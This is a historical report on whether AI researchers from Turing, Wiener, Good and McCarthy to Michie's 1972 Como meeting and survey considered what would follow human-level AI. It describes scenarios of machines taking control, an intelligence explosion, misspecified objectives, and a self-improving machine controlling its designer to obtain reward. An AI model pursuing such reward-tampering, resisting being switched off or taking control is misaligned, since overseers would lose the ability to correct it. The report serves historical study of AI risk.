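# Whether AI Researchers Planned for Human-Level AI, 1950 to 2026

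## What it means to plan for success in AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to build machines that reason, learn, use language and act. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and the other organisers of the 1956 summer programme at Dartmouth College, the field's official beginning, hoped to find out how to make machines solve problems "now reserved for humans" and improve themselves. Researchers have pursued that goal, with interruptions, for seventy years. Whether they also considered what would happen once they reached it is a separate question.

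Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, thinks that for a long time AI researchers did not plan for success. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he recalls reading David Lodge's novel *Small World* soon after he moved to Berkeley in the 1980s. In one scene, a young literary theorist asks a panel of eminent critics what follows if everyone agrees with them, and the critics are at a loss because they had cared more about the fight than about the truth. The scene made Russell think of a similar question for the leaders of AI: "What if you succeed?" The field had always wanted human-level or superhuman machines, he writes, but there was "little or no consideration" of what would happen if it got them.

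This report tests that claim, which Russell has made in stronger and weaker forms. He says there was "little or no" consideration of the question in the 1980s. By 2010, he says, many people had begun to worry about superhuman AI, though most were outside the field. *If We Succeed* (2022) says only that the AI literature seldom takes up the question, and *Defining Intelligence* (2017) says that existential risk has been "a thread in the field" at all times. These statements are compatible, but different evidence would refute each. A single lecture from the 1950s is enough to refute "no consideration" but not "seldom". Russell is also not neutral. Since 2014 he has said publicly that his own field may endanger humanity, and he and Peter Norvig ended their 1995 textbook with one of the exceptions to the neglect he describes, a section called "What If We Do Succeed?"

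### What would count as success

Human-level AI means, roughly, AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people can. Authors differ on how capable such a system must be. Russell prefers the term "general-purpose AI", meaning systems that can quickly learn to perform at a high level in any task environment where humans, or groups of humans, perform well. Most companies and many researchers now call human-level AI artificial general intelligence (AGI). Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field.

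The choice of definition can change the expected date of human-level AI by decades. In December 2024 AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers since 2016, asked when there would be an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article on the results, the answer was 2042, which left 18 years to prepare. When AI Impacts asked instead when it would be possible to automate every occupation, the answer was 2098, which left 74 years. The 56-year gap is surprising because an occupation is made up of tasks. AI Impacts does not know the cause, but suggests that the definitions and the framing of the questions explain part of it.

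AI may also not reach human level on a particular day. Russell points out that a single scale of intelligence does not fit machines, since a search engine has a superb memory but cannot plan, and a chess program is superb at planning but cannot remember. He doesn't expect AI to overtake people at a single moment, because by the time systems are general, they will already be far ahead in many areas. Opinion in 2026 fits that expectation. Cybernews, a technology news site, polled 103 researchers in October, defining AGI as a system that does a broad range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian account of the poll, reports that 22.3% of them thought AGI already existed, while 52.4% thought that reaching it would take a fundamental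 discovery. The poll is too small to settle anything about the field as a whole, but it does show that a policy that begins "when human-level AI arrives" has no clear starting date.

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users actually want. The usual illustration of failure is King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Russell uses the story to argue that a competent machine can do great harm without malice or consciousness if people cannot state their wishes completely and correctly. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In its surveys, AI Impacts asks about extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species, so a high number in answer to that question is not a forecast that everyone will die.

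### From mention to plan

People can take up a consequence of success in four ways, and arguments about the history of AI tend to run them together.

The least demanding way to plan for success is to mention it. Alan Turing did this in a 1951 lecture in Manchester, when he said that we should expect the machines to take control at some stage.

Studying a consequence means working out whether and how it would happen, or what would prevent it. For example, Russell and his colleagues used a simple mathematical model to show that a machine uncertain about what a person wants has no incentive to stop that person from switching it off.

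A research agenda is a published list of problems that its authors ask a field to work on. Russell's 2022 essay contains one. Its problems include how a machine should learn the wishes of people who act irrationally, and whose wishes it should serve when people want different things.

A plan for success sets out the steps to take if the research succeeds, who is responsible for them, and the conditions that trigger each one. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued such a plan for genetic engineering in 1976. Its guidelines matched each type of experiment to the precautions a laboratory had to take.

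Russell's complaint is largely that his colleagues mention success in AI without planning for it. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines able to design better machines would set off a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in machine intelligence. Russell says people read the argument, agree that it sounds right, "and then they just go back to work".

An agenda is also easy to mistake for a plan. A doctoral student could choose a research topic from Russell's list, but the list does not cover what a company should do in the week when one of its systems turns out to match its own research staff, who would decide, or what would make them stop. Even a good agenda does not guarantee that anyone will work on it.

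### Whose thinking counts, and how one can know it

"The field" includes university researchers, their associations and conferences, and the company laboratories that now build the most capable systems. The associations and conferences are chiefly the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) and NeurIPS, the large machine-learning conference. Such bodies can act for their members, as AAAI did when it convened a panel on the long-term future of AI in 2009. Philosophers and novelists are not part of the field, but their warnings still matter because we can examine how people in the field received them.

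The evidence has to be what researchers wrote down or told pollsters, because nobody can recover what they thought in private over seventy years. Textbooks show what professors thought newcomers should know, and the one by Russell and Norvig has reached over 1,300 universities in 118 countries. Research agendas show what researchers thought was worth working on. Polls reach researchers who never publish on the subject. Company documents matter because a company that builds human-level AI would have to carry out much of any plan for it.

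All of this evidence has limitations. For its latest survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading venues, and about one in ten replied. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less in the venues that supplied the names. Company documents might fill that gap, but companies have reputations to protect. Russell observed in 2017 that AI companies preferred not to talk about risk, since the press would illustrate the story with a Terminator robot. The absence of risk from a company document is therefore only weak evidence that nobody there had thought about it, and even when a document does express concern, that is weak evidence that anybody would act on it.

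### Why a field might not plan

The simplest reason is that the goal looked remote. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes a talk by Yoshua Bengio, a leading figure in deep learning, in which he says, "We thought AI would happen in decades or centuries." When asked in 1977, McCarthy gave a range of five to 500 years, which is hard to write a timetable around.

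Russell answers that experts can badly misjudge how far off an advance is. On 11 September 1933, for example, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day, after reading the report in *The Times*, Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. But Russell himself says that AI needs several breakthroughs where the physicists needed one, and the physicists still took five or six more years to demonstrate a chain reaction. One eminent physicist's mistake doesn't show that experts usually underestimate what is possible, and in AI they had often expected advances too soon.

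AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted in 1957 that "in a visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. In 1973 a report commissioned by the British government found that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. A second boom in the 1980s, built on expert systems (programs that encoded a specialist's knowledge as rules), also collapsed. Russell had twenty-five students in his Berkeley AI course in 1990. At a dinner in 1993, some Wall Street people told him that AI had failed and no longer existed. Researchers who spent those years persuading funders that the field was still viable presumably saw little to gain by asking what to do about machines smarter than people.

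Rewards may also help explain why few researchers planned for success. Since the beginning, researchers have defined an intelligent machine as one whose actions achieve its objectives, so a better machine is by definition a more capable one. There is also a financial incentive to build more capable machines. Russell cites Bill Gates's remark that solving machine learning would be worth ten Microsofts. The pressure in universities was a little different. Russell's first adviser at Stanford, Doug Lenat, was building a program that he meant to grow into an arbitrarily intelligent system, and he did not get tenure. Russell thinks Lenat's ideas were perhaps too ambitious for most of his academic colleagues, some of whom also found his papers lacking in rigour. If aiming openly at human-level AI could hurt an academic's career, it is understandable that few would make a career of studying what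 comes after it. This is one man's recollection of people he knew, though, and Russell offers his explanations as questions. He asks whether his colleagues are in a rut or on rails, or whether he is simply wrong about the danger.

A better defence of not planning is that plans can come too early. Russell accepts this, and gives the example of a health and safety officer a million years ago who forbids the discoverers of fire to use it because they might burn their hair and warm the planet, which would have been too soon. For fossil fuels, he thinks the right time was 100 to 120 years ago, when scientists had already worked out the warming effect and societies did not yet depend completely on such fuels. So whether researchers in a given decade should have had a plan depends partly on what they knew at the time that a plan could have used.

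### The geneticists at Asilomar

People most often compare AI to recombinant DNA research, where scientists did stop to consider the consequences. In the early 1970s biochemists learned to splice together DNA from different organisms, and called the result recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford had joined DNA from a monkey virus to bacterial genes. The virus carried tumour genes, and a colleague, Robert Pollack, worried about what would happen if such a hybrid got into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives both in laboratories and in the human gut. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Berg could not say for certain that his staff were safe, and he held off.

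Others pressed on, and in July 1974 Berg and a group of prominent colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to halt certain work until an international meeting could assess it. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, the request covered only two types of experiment: giving bacteria a resistance gene that their species did not already have, and linking genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small loops of DNA that bacteria copy and pass on. Many scientists protested, but all of them complied.

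About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They concluded, with some loud dissent, that the research should continue under strict rules, which the NIH issued in July 1976. The guidelines set three levels of biological containment and four levels of physical containment, which ranged from ordinary good practice to airlocks, protective clothing and showers on the way out. At the middle biological level, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million could survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines assigned each type of experiment a level on both scales and included a procedure for revising the rules as experience accumulated. The NIH paid for most of the research and could withhold the money.

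The dangers turned out to be slight. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Berg (2004) counts hundreds of millions of experiments without a documented hazard to public health, and he admits that the conference had few data. The geneticists made their plan before they had studied the risks much, and they relaxed it once they knew more. A sceptic could fairly say that they guarded against a danger that did not exist. Berg replies that the pause was short, and that it won public trust because the people who raised the alarm were the ones who wanted to do the experiments.

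Their motives were mixed. Alex Capron, who attended, remembers in WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) that the participants were mostly excited about the work ahead, and that the lawyers present warned them that others would step in if they did not regulate themselves. Hurlbut, in *Taking responsibility* (2025), sees the meeting's legacy as this model of scientists governing themselves, more than any rule it produced. It also helped that only a tiny number of people could do such experiments then, as the biologist Michael Imperiale told WBHM. Berg doubts that the method would work in disputes where economic self-interest is strong, as it is in AI.

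The Asilomar conference left aside the question of modifying the human genome, although Russell, who admires the geneticists, says they ruled out such experiments. Critics later faulted the conference for this omission, and for leaving aside biological warfare and the ethics of genetic screening. Berg answers that these possibilities were still far in the future, and that the participants had agreed to deal with them as they became "imminent and estimable". Asilomar is therefore a precedent for planning around the hazards of the next experiment. Its organisers put off the question of what would follow if genetic engineering succeeded because those consequences seemed far off, which is the same reason AI researchers have given for waiting.

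## First warnings and first rebuttals, 1950 to 1970

Turing made his remark about machines taking control on *The '51 Society*, a BBC discussion programme produced in Manchester. Each week, a panel that often included the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Michael Polanyi discussed a guest's talk. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), Turing reasoned that intelligent machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, and he likened the outcome to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Taylor and Dorin recount that Butler had already raised the idea in "Darwin Among the Machines", a letter published in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863.

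Turing did not explain how the machines would take over, and he may have been partly teasing. *Irony with a Point*, a scholarly study of his remarks about intelligent machines, places the passage in a discussion of intellectuals who would fear losing their jobs. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another, more sober statement from 1951, in which Turing asked where we would be if a machine thought more intelligently than we do. He said that even if we kept such machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", we would feel humbled as a species, and he thought the danger could reasonably make us anxious. He mentioned turning off the power only in passing, and did not ask whether a machine cleverer than its operators would let them do it. Russell and his colleagues took up that question more than sixty years later.

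### The Dartmouth proposal

Four years after Turing's talk, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) wrote *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, which called for ten men to study the subject for two months. They listed seven aspects of the problem, including language, artificial neural networks and the role of randomness in creative thought. The fifth was self-improvement. They thought a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself, that some existing schemes for this deserved further study, and that the question could also be studied abstractly.

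The four men wrote nothing about what might follow if a machine did improve itself. The proposal proper does not discuss risk, employment or control. The other pages of the seventeen-page typescript set out the men's qualifications and interests.

This omission is weak evidence about what the four men thought. They were applying for a summer's funding, and according to Wikipedia's *Dartmouth workshop*, the Rockefeller Foundation official they approached was already unsure whether there would be money for such a visionary project. The proposal does show that the organisers had half of the later intelligence explosion argument in 1955 and treated it as one of seven research topics.

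The name "artificial intelligence" also put some distance between the new field and Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. McCarthy preferred the new name partly because he did not want to have to accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him. Wiener would soon write more forcefully than anyone else about the technology's consequences.

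### Wiener's two arguments

In December 1959 Wiener lectured in Chicago to a committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, and *Science* published a version the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). Wiener rejected the whole attitude that there was no need to worry because nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, and people could therefore always step in and change what it was doing.

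His evidence was a program at IBM that played checkers (draughts). A simple checkers program scores each possible move by adding up factors such as the pieces gained and their mobility, each multiplied by a fixed weight, and plays the move with the highest score. The IBM program used factors supplied by its programmer, but it stopped from time to time to go through the record of past games and work out which weights would have corresponded best to winning. After ten to twenty hours of this, it could beat its programmer.

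Wiener saw two separate dangers in such machines, one of which comes from their speed. He accepted that people may eventually be able to understand anything a machine does, but said that they may not understand it until long after the machine has finished. He compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient with healthy muscles may be unable to stand because he gets no information about where his limbs are. Similarly, someone who is able to switch a machine off may not find out in time that he should. If a bottle factory runs on a program for maximum production, its owner may be bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

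This argument depends on whether the people in charge can follow what a machine is doing quickly enough to intervene, not on whether the machine has reached human-level intelligence. Wiener expected the brain to remain better than any machine at some level of thought for a long time, and he pointed out that a machine can do a task faster than people without being more intelligent than they are.

The other danger is that a machine will achieve the purpose it was given when its makers wanted something else. Wiener's main example was nuclear war, where he thought it quite likely that people would use learning machines to decide when to push the button. Such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity, and the weapons would change in the meantime anyway. It would have to learn from war games, as officers do, and a war game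 needs a rule for deciding who has won. If that rule differs from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points but sacrifices everything the country cares about, including its survival.

Wiener compared this to stories about magic that grants wishes too literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Describing what researchers now call the alignment problem, Wiener concluded that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

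The serious danger Wiener described comes from a machine that has the wrong purpose and works too fast for people to correct it. People could reduce this danger by keeping the machine slow enough for them to notice and correct errors, or by getting its purpose right, but Wiener doubted that they could count on either as machines improved. He compared their position to that of a slaveholder who wants his slave to be both intelligent and obedient, and said that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together.

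### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who wrote the checkers program, published a refutation of Wiener in *Science* in September 1960. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces its central passage. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and "it does not possess a will". He argued that, apart from occasional malfunctions, a machine puts out only what people have put in. Any intentions it seems to have were either specified in advance by the programmer or derived from those by following the programmer's rules. In his view, anyone who believed otherwise had to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

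If Samuel is right that machines have no will, some of Wiener's comparisons are misleading. His comparison of machines with slaves suggests a machine that has its own wishes and resents its orders, and his references to Butler suggest a struggle for mastery.

But Samuel's denial does not answer the argument about purposes, because people can supply all of a machine's intentions and still write down something other than what they meant. The machine in the war game doesn't want anything. It applies the rule for victory that people gave it, and the disaster happens because they wrote the wrong rule. Samuel's own account even describes how this could happen, since a programmer who specifies "maximise points" also unintentionally specifies every subsidiary aim that follows from it.

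Samuel's rebuttal does not answer Wiener's argument about speed either. Samuel was right that everything in his program came from him, in the sense that its moves followed from his code and the games it had played. But he could not predict those moves well enough to avoid losing to it. Wiener's argument depended on whether designers can foresee what a machine will do, and they can fail to foresee it even when they have determined everything it does.

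Samuel could have replied that if every bad outcome goes back to something a programmer specified, the cure is to specify things more carefully, which engineers do all the time. The dispute would then be about how hard it is to write down what people want, and whether they will find their mistakes before the machine acts on them. Wiener's examples suggest that getting the specification right is hard when nobody can rehearse the real event, but they do not show that it is impossible.

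Samuel still disagreed with Wiener two decades later. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, comments drafted in March 1981 on one of Wiener's early papers, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had later developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. Samuel thought it ironic that Wiener, who had died in 1964, did not live to see that his fears were "largely unjustified". In another draft, Samuel (1981) accused people who shared Wiener's outlook of doing science and civilisation a disservice by blaming computers for human failings. He told the mathematician who had asked for the comments that it was hard to write a satisfactory review when he disagreed with Wiener so much.

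In 1952 Wiener had written that machines were dangerous because they gave material form to "our own stupidities and shortcomings", not because they had an independent will. Samuel quoted this in one draft and called the conclusion "still valid". The quarrel looks odd because the two men agreed that machines have no will, and Wiener could have kept that view in 1960 without giving up either of his arguments.

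Samuel's verdict that the fears were unjustified is fair for the computers of 1981, which mostly stored and processed information. It is less convincing as a response to Wiener, who expected the danger to grow as machines became more capable. Samuel himself expected computers to move soon into many of the areas that Wiener had once thought closed to them, and added that this prospect would have made Wiener's obsession much worse.

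Other researchers were also writing about how people regarded thinking machines. A bibliography that Ptak (2011) reproduces lists *Attitudes toward Intelligent Machines*, an essay Paul Armer wrote for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The essay is dated 30 September 1960, two weeks after Samuel's reply, and the bibliography's compiler noted that it had an extensive list of references. The subject evidently had a literature by then, though it may have included little about what to do if the machines succeeded.

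Much of the public discussion was about other fears. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, sees Wiener's article as marking a new way of thinking about people and machines, at a time when many were worried about automation and nuclear war. American manufacturers had seven general-purpose digital machines in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later. In *Fortune*, Burck's *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964) grouped the sorcerer's apprentice with Frankenstein's monster and the androids of science-fiction magazines. Wiener had used the apprentice to make a point about instructions being followed literally, and this grouping made it easy to mistake his point for a fear of monsters.

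### Good's intelligence explosion

Good also thought that people were wrong to leave the subject to science fiction. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that the result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race. He gave a fuller version of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), a long technical paper in which it takes up one paragraph. That version grew out of talks he gave in 1962 and 1963.

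1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

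The first premise is a definition, so nobody can object to it, and the second is hard to deny. The third does not quite follow from them. If people managed to design the first ultraintelligent machine, a better designer than any of them should be able to design a machine at least as good. Whether it could design a better one depends on how much room for improvement is left and how hard the next improvement is to find.

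The fourth step is the weakest. Good needed each machine to design a substantially better successor, and to do so quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that the first redesign takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total time is 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, which never reaches four years, however many generations there are. If every redesign takes two years, the machines keep improving, but there is no explosion.

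| Redesigns completed | Years, if each takes half as long as the last | Years, if each takes two years | Years, if they take 2, 2/2, 2/3, 2/4 and so on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 3.88 | 10 | 4.57 |
| 10 | 3.996 | 20 | 5.86 |
| 100 | just under 4 | 200 | 10.37 |

In the last column, design times shrink at every step, but their total still grows without limit, so the series never ends. Such a series ends only if the times shrink fast enough. Halving them each time is sufficient but not necessary. If each redesign took 90% as long as the one before, the series would still end within twenty years.

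Real machines could not keep halving their design times forever. If each generation took half as long as the last, the tenth would have about a day and a half for design, construction and testing. Good imagined a machine with a vast number of artificial neurons, and nobody could build new hardware on that scale so quickly. A machine that only rewrote its own programs would not need new hardware, but it would still have to test the new code. The halving could therefore stop after a few rounds, leaving progress very fast but steady.

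The size of the improvements also matters. If the first redesign adds ten units of ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before, an endless series of redesigns adds only twenty units, even if they all happen within four years. Good's argument establishes that machines could contribute to their own improvement, but not that the improvement would speed up. That is an empirical question, and researchers had little to measure until AI systems began to do AI research.

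Good gave a reason to think machines would not stay at human level for long. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if someone could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He offered no evidence for the figure, but the point is reasonable, because it is easier to add components to a machine than to a person.

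Gizmodo observes that people who quote the passage usually leave out the proviso about docility. The proviso is peculiar because Good wanted the machine to tell us how to control it, but we could rely on its advice only if it were already on our side. A more charitable reading is that the first machine might be docile enough to help us control its successors. In that case the first machine's purposes would have to be right, which was Wiener's problem, and Good's argument implies that people may have only a short time to notice a mistake.

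Good supported building an ultraintelligent machine. His paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man" depends on building one early, and he thought it might solve problems created by "microbes and men". He cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and valued the machine at a million times as much. But he added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the value could be negative. If the sign is uncertain, the size of the value is as much a reason for caution as for haste. Good also wrote that the human race might become redundant, and asked whether a machine could feel pain and whether it would be right to dismantle an obsolete one.

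Good found it "curious" that his point about the last invention was so seldom made outside science fiction. His remark is contemporary evidence for Russell's milder claim, that the AI literature rarely discussed success. It also counts against the stronger claim, because Good was discussing success in a technical paper, and his argument later appeared in textbooks.

### What they proposed to do

Turing's only suggestion was the off switch. The Dartmouth organisers suggested nothing, and Samuel thought there was no such danger to prepare for.

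Wiener wanted people's understanding of their machines to keep pace with what the machines could do, and he wanted scientists to use their full imagination to work out where a new technique might lead. He rejected the "naive assumption" that the faster we put new powers to use, the better. Good, by contrast, wanted his machine built early.

In February 1964, a few weeks before his death, Wiener was a little more specific in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, published in U.S. News & World Report. He called it "top-level foolishness" to let machines decide on nuclear war by artificial criteria of success. He wanted them used to work out the consequences of pushing the button in many different circumstances, and especially to identify when not to push it. He thought people could not unlearn how to build computers but did not have to use every new weapon as soon as they had it.

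The magazine also asked Robert Fano, who directed MIT's large computing project, whether it was time to halt computer technology. Fano said that trying to stop it would be like trying to stop a river from reaching the sea, and that people should instead build dams and control the flow. He also compared the computer to a knife, which is dangerous in irresponsible hands. That comparison covers misuse but not Wiener's case, in which responsible people give a machine the wrong instructions.

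In 1959 Good proposed giving the machines "the aim of serving human beings", which he called the important thing, but he did not say how to do it. He suggested research in his 1965 paper, but the main sections after the one on the machine's value cover communication, meaning, recall and the organisation of the brain, all of which would help someone build the machine. Neither Good nor Wiener said who should check a machine's purposes, or how capable machines would have to become before the checking began.

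## Polls, conferences and the turn to jobs, 1970 to 1990

Good (1970) repeated his argument that an ultra-intelligent machine would arrive within a few decades, and this time proposed starting an association to deal with its dangers. Two years later, ten men met in Italy to discuss such dangers at the invitation of one of Good's closest friends. Nearly all of them worked in the field.

### Ten men on Lake Como

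The friend was Donald Michie, who had worked with Good as a codebreaker at Bletchley Park during the war and now directed machine intelligence research at the University of Edinburgh. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, reconstructs the meeting from Michie's papers and those of the Rockefeller Foundation, which paid for it. In April 1971 Michie was planning to discuss possible threats to humanity, and listed unemployment, damage to people's intellectual self-image and military dangers. He wanted to call the meeting "The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker". By the time the group met at the Villa Serbelloni, from 11 to 15 June 1972, he had changed "social responsibility" to "social implications", and the participants discussed benefits as well as threats.

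McCarthy, by then at Stanford, was one of the ten. Others came from Xerox, IBM, Mitsubishi and several universities. The only outsider was Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland, whom Michie invited as a "lay assessor" because of Balfour's personal interest in the subject. William Olson, who ran the villa, thought the group badly needed social anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers. Michie's reading list was also narrow, and included Good's 1965 paper but not Wiener's.

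Even so, the group drew up a good list of risks. They thought people might lose freedom by handing decisions to machines, and might lose control of systems too complex to understand. Automatic systems for running cities might disregard human values. Political megalomaniacs might use machine intelligence, democracies might use it to watch and coerce their citizens, and countries might enter a cut-throat competition to develop it. The group had a few countermeasures in mind, such as state control of access to large databases, and research on programs that could understand other programs.

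They could not agree on whether to do anything yet. McCarthy had told Michie in April that he doubted the meeting would be useful. He expected programs to become more intelligent than people in every way, though he could not say when, and he thought a machine that equalled human intelligence would surpass people with the next generation of computers. But he thought policy could wait until researchers understood intelligence well enough to build it. By then, he thought, they would also know much more about the consequences of each policy, and they could ask the machine for its opinion.

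The last suggestion has the same weakness as Good's proviso about docility. The rest of the argument depends on researchers understanding intelligence before they build it. McCarthy hoped they would, and he recommended an approach that required it. He thought the alternative, a system that improves itself in ways its designers do not understand, could be dangerous. If such a machine's goal were to get its designer to press a reward button, controlling him might be easier than pleasing him. McCarthy considered the attempts of 1972 too primitive to worry about. But as Powell points out, researchers later largely abandoned the symbolic methods of that period for neural networks, which learn from data and are much less well understood by their designers. McCarthy's case for waiting was reasonable given how he expected people to build AI, but it became much weaker when they built it another way.

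At the end of the week the group signed a statement that they could now see "a wide range of increasingly important social consequences" following from their field. They added that machine intelligence needed more time to develop, and made no commitments. Balfour warned Michie that the others showed little support for going further. Michie still asked for £4,000 for a two-year study, and tried in 1974, 1975 and 1976 to arrange a second conference on the Greek island of Spetsai. He failed each time, partly because he could not find enough participants. By then he wrote to the banker about the social effects of AI more than to anyone else.

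Margaret Boden, a philosopher and historian of the field, later wrote that McCarthy had refused to attend because it was too soon to speculate. Powell's documents show that he did attend. This matters for Russell's claim because the researchers there spent five days considering the consequences of success, wrote down several that people still worry about, and decided to leave them for later.

### Michie's questionnaire

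Michie gave the participants the same questionnaire on the first and last days. He asked when machines would approach adult human intelligence, whether human intellectual and cultural life would improve or atrophy as a result, and how great the risk of an eventual "take-over" was. He also put his questions to 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, and published the answers in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973), a paper in *Nature*.

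According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, the respondents were split roughly evenly between expecting human-level machines in twenty years, in fifty years and in more than fifty. Hardly anyone expected them sooner. Most thought achieving the field's goals would enrich human culture. Of those who answered the question about takeover, about half called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming".

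Sixty-three people answered this question, and the median was fifty years, or 2022. The dates are imprecise because, as AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* notes, there seem to have been only five possible answers, so somebody who expected human-level machines in 35 years may have rounded up to fifty. The people who chose fifty years did better than those who chose twenty, who were clearly wrong. The fifty-year answers do not support the common belief that everyone in early AI expected success almost immediately.

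AI Impacts could not tell whether Michie had run the poll himself. Powell found that Michie used the same questions at the villa, which makes it very likely that he ran it. Michie wrote little about his method, so nobody can say how he chose the 67, how many others he approached, or what they understood by "takeover". If he asked mostly friends, as he did for the conference, the poll may describe one circle of researchers better than the field.

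Even with these doubts, it is striking that about half of the respondents thought the risk of takeover was at least substantial. But their answers committed them to nothing, and the poll included no question about what anyone should do. The geneticists who stopped two kinds of experiment in 1974 could identify work planned for the following months. The machines of 1972 could not take over anything, so an AI researcher who expected the danger to come in 2022 had no similar experiment to stop.

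Michie was less confident than Samuel that machines put out only what people put in. In the same article, Michie wrote that Samuel's checkers program had helped to discredit cruder versions of that doctrine by outplaying Samuel. Michie proposed two modest measures: procedures for auditing computer programs, and programs to teach people how to use intelligent systems.

### A forecast in rounds

Expert polling soon reached the field's main conference, IJCAI, which met at Stanford in August 1973. *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973), a paper presented there by researchers at Lockheed and the Stanford Research Institute, used the Delphi method of polling experts to study plausible applications of AI and their possible effects. The conference also gave three sessions to the funding, applications and impact of AI,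 which *Notes on the social impacts of artificial intelligence* (1973), published in a newsletter for AI researchers, calls a "timely burst of attention".

In a Delphi study, experts answer a set of questions separately, usually without knowing who said what. The organisers then send everyone a summary of the answers, often with the reasons given by those who disagreed most with the rest, and the experts may revise their answers. They repeat this for a few rounds and report the median and the spread. Suppose five experts expect a robot driver in 1980, 1985, 1990, 2000 and 2030. The median is 1990. The expert who said 2030 explains that seeing the road is much harder than steering. In the next round, the experts who said 1990 and 2000 change their answers to 1995 and 2005, and the median rises to 1995.

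The method is meant to keep the most eminent expert from deciding the group's answer. It cannot supply knowledge that none of the experts has. If their answers converge, the experts may have persuaded one another, or those with unusual views may just have got tired of defending them.

Asking about applications also makes it easy to miss what worried Good and McCarthy. A panel can predict when a medical adviser or an industrial robot will arrive, and judge whether each would be welcome, without considering what happens when one machine can do all of these jobs and design its successor. According to Powell, the study had a "strong mood of optimism". Michie later made it the only preliminary reading for a course he proposed at Edinburgh on the philosophy and social implications of machine intelligence.

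### Weizenbaum and the tasks to refuse

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought his colleagues were asking the wrong question. In 1972 he complained in *Science* that essays on computers and society usually ended by relying on the computer scientist to protect everyone. His book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) argued that computers should not do certain things, even if they can. Because nobody knew how to make a computer wise, he argued, people should not give computers tasks that require wisdom.

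*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society* (Rosenberg, 1988) quotes Weizenbaum on two kinds of application that people should avoid or approach with the utmost caution. He called the first kind "obscene", meaning that the mere idea should disgust any civilised person. It included a proposal to connect an animal's visual system and brain to a computer, and machines that replace people in tasks that call for respect, understanding or love, such as psychotherapy. The second kind has irreversible side effects that nobody can entirely foresee.

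Wiener had mainly described machines that go wrong, but Weizenbaum's objection to an automatic therapist or judge would stand even if the machine performed as well as its designers hoped, because he thought people owe one another certain kinds of attention. Richard Gregory, a psychologist whose paper Michie circulated before the Como meeting, had made a similar point about a machine judge in 1971. He thought this was a moral question that nobody could settle by measuring outcomes.

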